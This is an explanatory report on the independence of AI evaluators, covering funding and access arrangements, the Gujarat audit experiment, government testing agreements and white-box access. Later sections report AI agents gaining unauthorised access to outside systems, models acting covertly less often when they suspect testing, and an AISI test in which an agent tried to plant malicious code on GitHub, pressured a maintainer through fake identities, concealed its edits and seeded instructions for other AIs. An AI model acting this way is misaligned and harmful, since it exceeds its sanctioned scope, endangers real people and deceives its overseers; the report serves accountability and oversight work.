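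METR takes no money from AI companies, and its conflict of interest policy commits it to disclosing any conflict it can't remove. Its published criticism of Anthropic also suggests that it doesn't simply approve whatever the company writes. Social ties could still affect smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge, and outsiders can't see most of those. Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access, a power banks don't have over their supervisors.

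### The Claude incidents

Preparing evidence for an outside investigation can uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cyber tests. The company had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, using an AI agent to look for tests in which Claude might have had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into an outside system in January 2026.

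Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

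The larger search makes it less likely that Anthropic missed another incident of this kind, but the company chose the records, designed the scan and used its own model as the reviewer. An outside team could test the scan by planting transcripts of known incidents and counting how many the scan catches. The team could also read a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage didn't flag.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents. METR had not published any findings by 5 December, so the public account of what Claude did still comes from Anthropic. METR's *Updates* and home page list no report on the incidents, although METR does list an investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

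### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator that interviews a company's staff also depends on what the staff feel free to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

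The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

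Both sides could be partly right. A researcher whose job includes talking to METR could still share something the company's rules don't allow, and a company could enforce those rules more strictly when it dislikes what the evaluator is learning. To judge this, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what OpenAI's agreement with METR permitted, and how the company had treated similar cases.

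Whatever the reason for the firings, OpenAI employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A developer could reduce this problem by putting in writing what staff may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Evaluators could also ask to interview staff without a manager present. The FDA learned of the manipulated Zolgensma data only after someone inside the company spoke up, and an AI evaluator that can't demand documents depends even more on such people.

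## The Gujarat audit experiment and who pays the tester

METR's critics suspect that its ties to AI companies soften its findings, but nobody has compared AI evaluators who depend on developers with similar ones who don't. Economists have made that comparison for pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. They changed how auditors were assigned and paid at about half of the plants in the study, then had other people repeat some of the measurements to see whose reports were accurate.

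### Plants that hired their own auditors

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked. Every plant that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private audit firms. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney. The audit firm then sent its report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

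The system had formal safeguards. Audit staff needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified each team every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the regulator did little to check the auditors' work, and a firm that reported high readings could lose the client.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) on average for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

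### What the experiment changed

The study covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile factories. In 2009 and 2010, 233 plants came under a reformed system and 240 kept the usual one.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the reform group, and the plant had to use that auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

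In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Auditors knew that repeat visits were possible but not where they would happen. Even a 20% repeat rate is a serious risk for an auditor who regularly invents readings. If an auditor makes up ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that the colleges repeat at least one is 89% (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.893).

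Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise measurements at some of the plants under the usual system. The auditors there had no warning, so the results show how they normally behaved.

### How far the reports were from the truth

The readings for dust in chimney smoke were the most suspicious. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, and 73% had readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit. In the repeat measurements, 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that narrow band. If plants had been aiming to stay just within the rules, the repeat readings would have bunched there too. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were fabricating data.

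The table gives approximate results for all eight pollutants in the comparison, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Share of readings within the limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest readings ten days apart won't match exactly, but this variation should raise some readings and lower others. It can't explain errors that so consistently favoured the plants. Some false reporting continued after the reform, with 39% of auditors' dust readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

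In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reformed plants, so the reform hadn't simply attracted more honest firms. A narrower comparison of each firm's errors, measured against the repeat readings, showed a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant.

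### Less pollution at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants under both systems. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the true effect could be very small. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

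The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from plants far above them. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

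### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Testing every combination of these three changes and accuracy pay would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of only about 30 each.

The evidence on the bonus for accuracy, which started a year later, is weaker. When the bonus began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but no randomly chosen group of reformed plants went without it, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise.

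The experiment therefore can't show whether independent payment, the part people most often want to copy, would have worked alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would have. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and nobody checking the readings could skip the work or take a bribe from the plant. Repeat measurements alone would also be weak, because plants would still prefer to hire lenient auditors.

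Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries, or over a longer period, when the people doing the repeat measurements might start to collude with the auditors. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits, very tentatively, at $7,300.

Repeat measurement is the part of the reform that carries over best to AI. A second team can rerun a cyber test if the same version of the model is still available, but it would have a harder time checking a judgement, such as METR's view that a company's safeguards deserve little weight. AI evaluators also lack the backing of a regulator like Gujarat's, so an accurate report may do less to change a developer's behaviour.

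The reform also left two problems unsolved, because independent auditors can report honestly only on what they see. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls properly for the day, much as Volkswagen's cars did in laboratory emissions tests. And in each year about 30% of the plants under the reform submitted no audit, roughly the same share as before the experiment.

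### Payment, choice, access and ownership

In Gujarat, the plant chose and paid the auditor. In AI, one party often chooses the evaluator and another pays. The developer controls access to the model and sometimes owns the test.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the developer can withdraw | Who owns the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The government, if the developer agrees to take part | Access to unreleased models | Mostly the institutes, with some material from developers |
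| METR | Donors, while developers provide free model use | METR and the developer, by agreement | Access to models and records, and free use | Mostly METR, though its reviews rely on developers' evidence |
| Commercial evaluators | Usually the developer | The developer | Access and the next contract | Depends on the contract |

Commercial evaluators most resemble Gujarat's old auditors. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes a growing industry in which the companies under assessment pay the assessors. OpenAI's stated rule that payment never depends on the results is necessary, but a tester paid a fixed fee still has a reason to please the company in order to win the next contract.

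METR takes no fee from developers, but the free model access they give it would be expensive to replace, and its need for good working relationships with them has already made it reluctant to object to redactions. AISI and CAISI have public budgets, but a developer can still refuse to let them test its next model. Changing who pays would therefore do little to make METR or the government institutes more independent, because they depend on developers mainly for access.

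Individual staff can also have something to gain. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The AEF-1 checklist asks whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the correct answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks separately, so readers could take them into account, but a less open evaluator could have left them out and still answered the question truthfully.

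The checklist question also doesn't cover people who recently left a developer. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could easily adopt a similar rule and add a question about job offers.

It is harder to deal with assessors who take money from a competitor of the developer they assess. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, an interpretability company, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

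Donors have interests too. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that many of the forum's members grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put large sums into reducing risks from advanced AI. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have faced political attacks over such ties. A donor worried about AI might push an evaluator towards alarming conclusions, while one with shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring ones. Publishing the names and financial interests of large donors would let readers judge for themselves.

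### FrontierMath

The FrontierMath case shows why it matters who owns the test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original math problems that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch kept most of them private.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved at most 2%. Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. It became widely known only in January 2025 that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known this.

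Epoch said its contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders had no way to check whether it kept it. A company can also benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing the harness or model version that does best on similar problems.

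Epoch's remedy was a withheld set. It planned to keep back the solutions to 50 problems and compare models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. This is a sound method if Epoch chooses the 50 at random, so that they are about as hard as the others. But the set wasn't ready when OpenAI announced its score, and 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model solves about 25% of all the problems, and OpenAI has seen the answers to 250 of them:

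standard error of the gap = √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.067

The gap between the two scores would have to reach about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so a five-point advantage would usually go undetected.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the o3 model that OpenAI had released to the public and got a score of about 10%. Comparing this with OpenAI's December score doesn't show whether access to the problems had helped OpenAI, because the released model was a different version, OpenAI may have used a stronger harness and more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

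The terms of OpenAI's funding were a bigger problem than the funding itself. Difficult benchmarks are expensive to write, and a developer can pay for one without seeing the answers. Epoch could have insisted on keeping the answers from OpenAI, or at least on the right to name its funder from the first day.

### A fund that chooses the evaluator

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want the largest AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they cite ($19 billion to $100 billion). Two contributions of $50 million would roughly equal AISI's annual budget.

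An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, rotate them after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Companies that retaliated against an assessor would face sanctions.

This plan would introduce central payment and outside selection, two of the changes made in Gujarat. But it doesn't include routine repeat tests, which Duflo and colleagues considered essential for the other changes to work. The fund could set aside part of its budget for a second team to rerun a random sample of each assessor's tests.

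The Gujarat experiment also didn't test whether companies would agree to such a fund, because the researchers raised the money themselves and the regulator made the plants take part. An AI company could decline to contribute, or contribute and then give the fund's assessors poor access. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' Frontier Model Forum provide the first money. That might get the fund started sooner, but the developers shouldn't then be able to appoint the people who choose the assessors.

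### Auditing standards and federal research centres

Brundage and colleagues would leave more of the market in place and regulate the auditors. Their proposal, led by the auditing research institute AVERI, includes mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

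A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards. The nonprofit would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. That board can investigate and fine accountants, but companies still hire the firms that audit them. A version for AI would have to rerun some of the auditors' tests, as well as read their files, to provide the kind of check that worked in Gujarat.

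Some signatories of this proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work from a larger auditing market. That possible gain is a reason to look closely at who would write the standards, but not to dismiss the idea, because the proposed rules would also restrict these organisations.

A third proposal avoids developers' money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors in the classified testing scheme under Executive Order 14409. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for funding. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department.

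This looks like a good fit for classified cyber tests. It is less suitable for politically sensitive ones, because the centres depend on government funding and might hesitate to contradict the government. The public would also see little of their classified work, and the centres would still need developers to hand over their models.

### Expertise and cost

Random assignment works only if there are enough qualified evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms using standard instruments, while few teams can test the most advanced AI models well. Methods for testing these models are also still changing, and Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A random draw that included inexperienced firms could produce independent reports that miss the main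 dangers.

Rotation also has a drawback. METR's team spent eleven weeks on its autumn assessment of Anthropic, and a new team would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to get to know a client. For AI, an outside body could appoint one team from a short list of qualified teams for two or three years, while a different team reran some of the first team's tests.

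Those reruns needn't be expensive. In the earlier example comparing two harnesses, repeating a random fifth of the runs would cost about $4,800 in computing, though staff time would cost more.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that small companies will go without assessments that cost too much, and argues that requirements should match the risks. Cost is a stronger objection to auditing every AI product than to auditing the few companies with the most capable models, which can easily afford audits.

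### The auditors due by 31 December

Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors, under a voluntary accord that they signed in September 2026. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
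|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Desai says the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and could benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is correct because a company could meet the deadline by hiring a friendly firm to look at a narrow set of controls.

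Desai also points out that the work needs two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, while traditional auditors know how to check a company's controls and records. Neither group can necessarily do the other's job, and the companies had only four weeks from the announcement to find someone who could do both.

The order of the deadlines creates another difficulty, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for their controls have to be in place. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works. But if the auditor helps the company write the standards, it will later have to judge its own work, which is one of the conflicts Desai warns about.

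Under the current plan, each company hires its own auditor, as each plant did under Gujarat's old system. The plan has fewer formal safeguards, since Gujarat certified its auditors and limited how long they could work for one plant. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. In the meantime, it could ask the companies to publish each auditor's name, fee, scope and other business with the company, and to let CAISI rerun a random sample of the auditor's tests.

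## Access by voluntary agreement in the United States and Britain

CAISI could rerun an auditor's tests only if the developer let it use the model. Almost everything that CAISI and AISI learn about unreleased models depends on such permission, which companies give under voluntary agreements. Only some of the agreements' terms are public.

### The first agreements and a joint test

The US institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. But they did not provide for telling the public about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

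Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that Musk's company xAI had also signed an agreement with the institute by March 2025. Musk was then leading a drive to cut the federal workforce, so for a time he had influence over the survival of the institute that was testing his company. The institute's staff, most of them still on probation, feared for its future, but it escaped the cuts.

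In autumn 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes separate tests by each institute in biology, cyber, software development and safeguards. The institutes shared their findings with Anthropic before the release and published them four weeks after it.

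The cyber results show a drawback of dividing the work this way. On 40 public challenges, the US institute found that the new model solved 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference of one challenge. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and found the new model ahead by 36% to 29% on those at "apprentice" level. Using different tests broadens coverage, but neither institute repeated the other's, so nobody could tell whether the results diverged because of the tasks, the harness or chance. The safeguard results are more convincing, because both institutes got past the safeguards using their own selections of jailbreaks.

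The British institute also decided not to publish its biology findings, so readers could not use them to check a worrying result in the American ones. The American tests found that the model, with access to bioinformatics software, sometimes did better than human experts on research questions.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda of understanding, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

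NIST gave some of the terms in its announcement. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can join the tests, which can take place in classified environments. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

The announcement doesn't say whether CAISI may publish a result without the developer's consent, or whether a developer can withdraw. No law requires a company to take part, so it can presumably stop, or withhold a particular model, whatever the agreement says.

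The announcement soon disappeared from CAISI's website. CNN reported that the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with an executive order President Trump planned to sign. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented that order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

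The pause either had exceptions or didn't last, since CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 23 July. For American models, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found some and told only the companies, or found fewer because it has less money and fewer staff. CAISI has about $15 million this year and roughly 30 staff, while AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

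CAISI's independence from its own government is also in doubt. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3 calls for a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework, both within 60 days.

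The benchmark measures advanced cyber capabilities. It is the responsibility of the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department. NIST is only one of several bodies they must consult, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The wording is unclear about who decides this. The three agencies have to "determine the threshold", but a later sentence gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult CISA and White House officials, among others. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold, but it could also mean that the agencies set it and the director decides which models have reached it. Under a third reading, which Senator Ted Budd offered in a June letter to the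 White House (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*), the agencies set the threshold and the director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

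The order's 30-day maximum is about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues propose as a minimum for their lightest level of access. But the order sets no minimum. It also doesn't specify what the agencies can access, such as a helpful-only version of the model or its chain of thought. It does set requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure to protect the developer's interests.

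The order rules out using this section to create any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The definition already excludes models that could help someone make a biological weapon, unless they are also good at cyberattacks.

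Companies still have a strong reason to cooperate. Transformer reports that the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A developer that declined voluntary review would have to worry about similar measures. But the evaluators seem to have gained little from this pressure. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline, and Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision.

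### The framework that only some companies have read

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and kept it private. The framework is not classified, but the benchmark and the threshold are (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that unclassified material wasn't necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

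Most public information comes from press reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government would store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them, and that officials from several offices would take part in the review. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent joint comments to the White House, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The request is reasonable, since reviewing every small variation would be unworkable. But unless the framework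 limits how much the versions can differ, some users could receive a model that the government hasn't tested.

Other companies had no such chance to comment. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and a coalition from both left and right wants the White House to publish the document. Small developers will find it hard to prepare for a review if only their larger competitors have read the rules.

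Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the framework rested on. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments to enforce the request, as it announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

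The government released 132 pages within two weeks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, received a copy and found nearly everything of interest blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the administration then declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

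### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer could train its model on published questions or adjust it to score just below a known threshold. Volkswagen's software could recognise an official emissions test because the driving schedules were public. Attackers might also use detailed results to choose a model for each kind of attack. Budd urged the White House to let CAISI publish its research, but only "to the extent possible", and acknowledged the risk that adversaries could steal American technology.

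These reasons apply much less to the framework. The government could disclose who reviews a model, for how long and with what access, without revealing any test questions. NIST's AITE programme already hides its test data but publishes its plans and scores.

Outsiders can't check a classified result. If the agencies tested a model with too low a token limit, for example, the model could stay below the threshold and go to customers without further review. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether officials had been stricter with one company than with another. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that secret terms known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". There is no public evidence that either has happened, but the redactions make such evidence hard to find.

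It is unclear whether the agencies have the staff to do the work well. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Officials also disagreed about whether to route testing through the NSA. Opponents told CNN that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

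The government could let security-cleared reviewers from outside the three agencies repeat a random sample of the tests and publish only whether the results agreed. This would reveal nothing about the questions and would give the public some of the assurance that repeat measurements gave in Gujarat.

### The dispute over deep access

Evaluators with early access to a model may still see too little of it to trust their results. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should now assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box test.

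Apollo Research's best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. These changes suggest that the model's suspicion of being tested affected its behaviour. Evaluators can't run this experiment with ordinary black-box access, which doesn't let them edit a model's reasoning.

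Reading a model's reasoning isn't always enough to detect evaluation awareness either. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. The higher figure depends on how well Anthropic's method recognises awareness, which an outside evaluator can't check without similar access to the model's internal activity.

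Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to get the model's activations routinely. Whenever a developer suppresses the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo also wants evaluators to have "steerable" endpoints on which the developer has done the same. AISI could have used such an endpoint to test whether Opus 4.7 still never continued sabotage when it was less suspicious of being tested.

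The main objection to deeper access is that it creates more ways to steal or leak a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and set out these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators.

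Their list has seven categories of risk. Someone could steal a model, including by training a copy on its answers, or learn enough about how the developer built it to make a similar one. An attacker could alter the model or get around its safeguards. Staff could expose sensitive material by accident, criminals could obtain an evaluator's login details, and an evaluator's access could stay open after the work ends.

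Hurel and colleagues' most relevant example is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Most of their other examples come from elsewhere in the technology industry, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The theft of METR's key in March 2026 shows that evaluators are real targets.

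The LLaMA leak is a strong argument against giving evaluators a copy of the weights, but a weaker one against Apollo Research's proposal, because an evaluator can read activations on a machine that the developer controls. Apollo Research itself suggests isolated environments for sensitive tests. Hurel and colleagues also reject a blanket restriction, partly because a competitor can train a copy of a model without white-box access, using only its answers.

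The two sides therefore agree on more than it first appears, but they still have to settle who must justify a refusal. Apollo Research would have developers give outside evaluators whatever access their own testers had used, unless the developer could show that the evaluators didn't need it. Apollo's business is this kind of testing, so it would benefit from the rule. But the rule would also spare evaluators from arguing for each item, because the developer has already decided what its own testers need.

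Using the same labels doesn't guarantee the same access. Hurel and colleagues base their three levels on those of Charnock and colleagues, but they put some items at a different level:

| Item | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | AL1 | AL2 for the raw version | Minimum |
| System prompt | AL1 | AL2 | Not listed |
| Fine-tuning | AL2 | AL2 | Minimum |
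| Activations | AL3 | AL2 for a selection, AL3 in full | Minimum |

A developer that promised "AL1 access" could therefore withhold the chain of thought and still meet one of the definitions, so an agreement should list each item of access by name.

### The British test that reached real people

Hurel and colleagues focus on people who misuse or mishandle access, and mostly leave aside the possibility that the model itself will misbehave. A model did misbehave at AISI in July 2026, as the institute described in its *Incident Report*.

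AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. It had also given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

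An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent real people messages, some with harmful files, and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

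AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Access to the models was closed to all users later that day, and the National Cyber Security Centre was briefed, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI's review found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

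Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These counts aren't a fair comparison of the two models, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

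AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope, though agents also misbehaved in runs without it. The prompt listed the networks agents could attack and some systems they couldn't, but didn't specify how they could use the internet. AISI acknowledges it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. It also can't be certain when the agents knew their actions were real.

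The institute has since begun adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, and staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation. It will also monitor runs as they happen, with the ability to block actions outside the task, and add checks to confirm that the intended solution works. AISI is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and it planned an independent review by METR.

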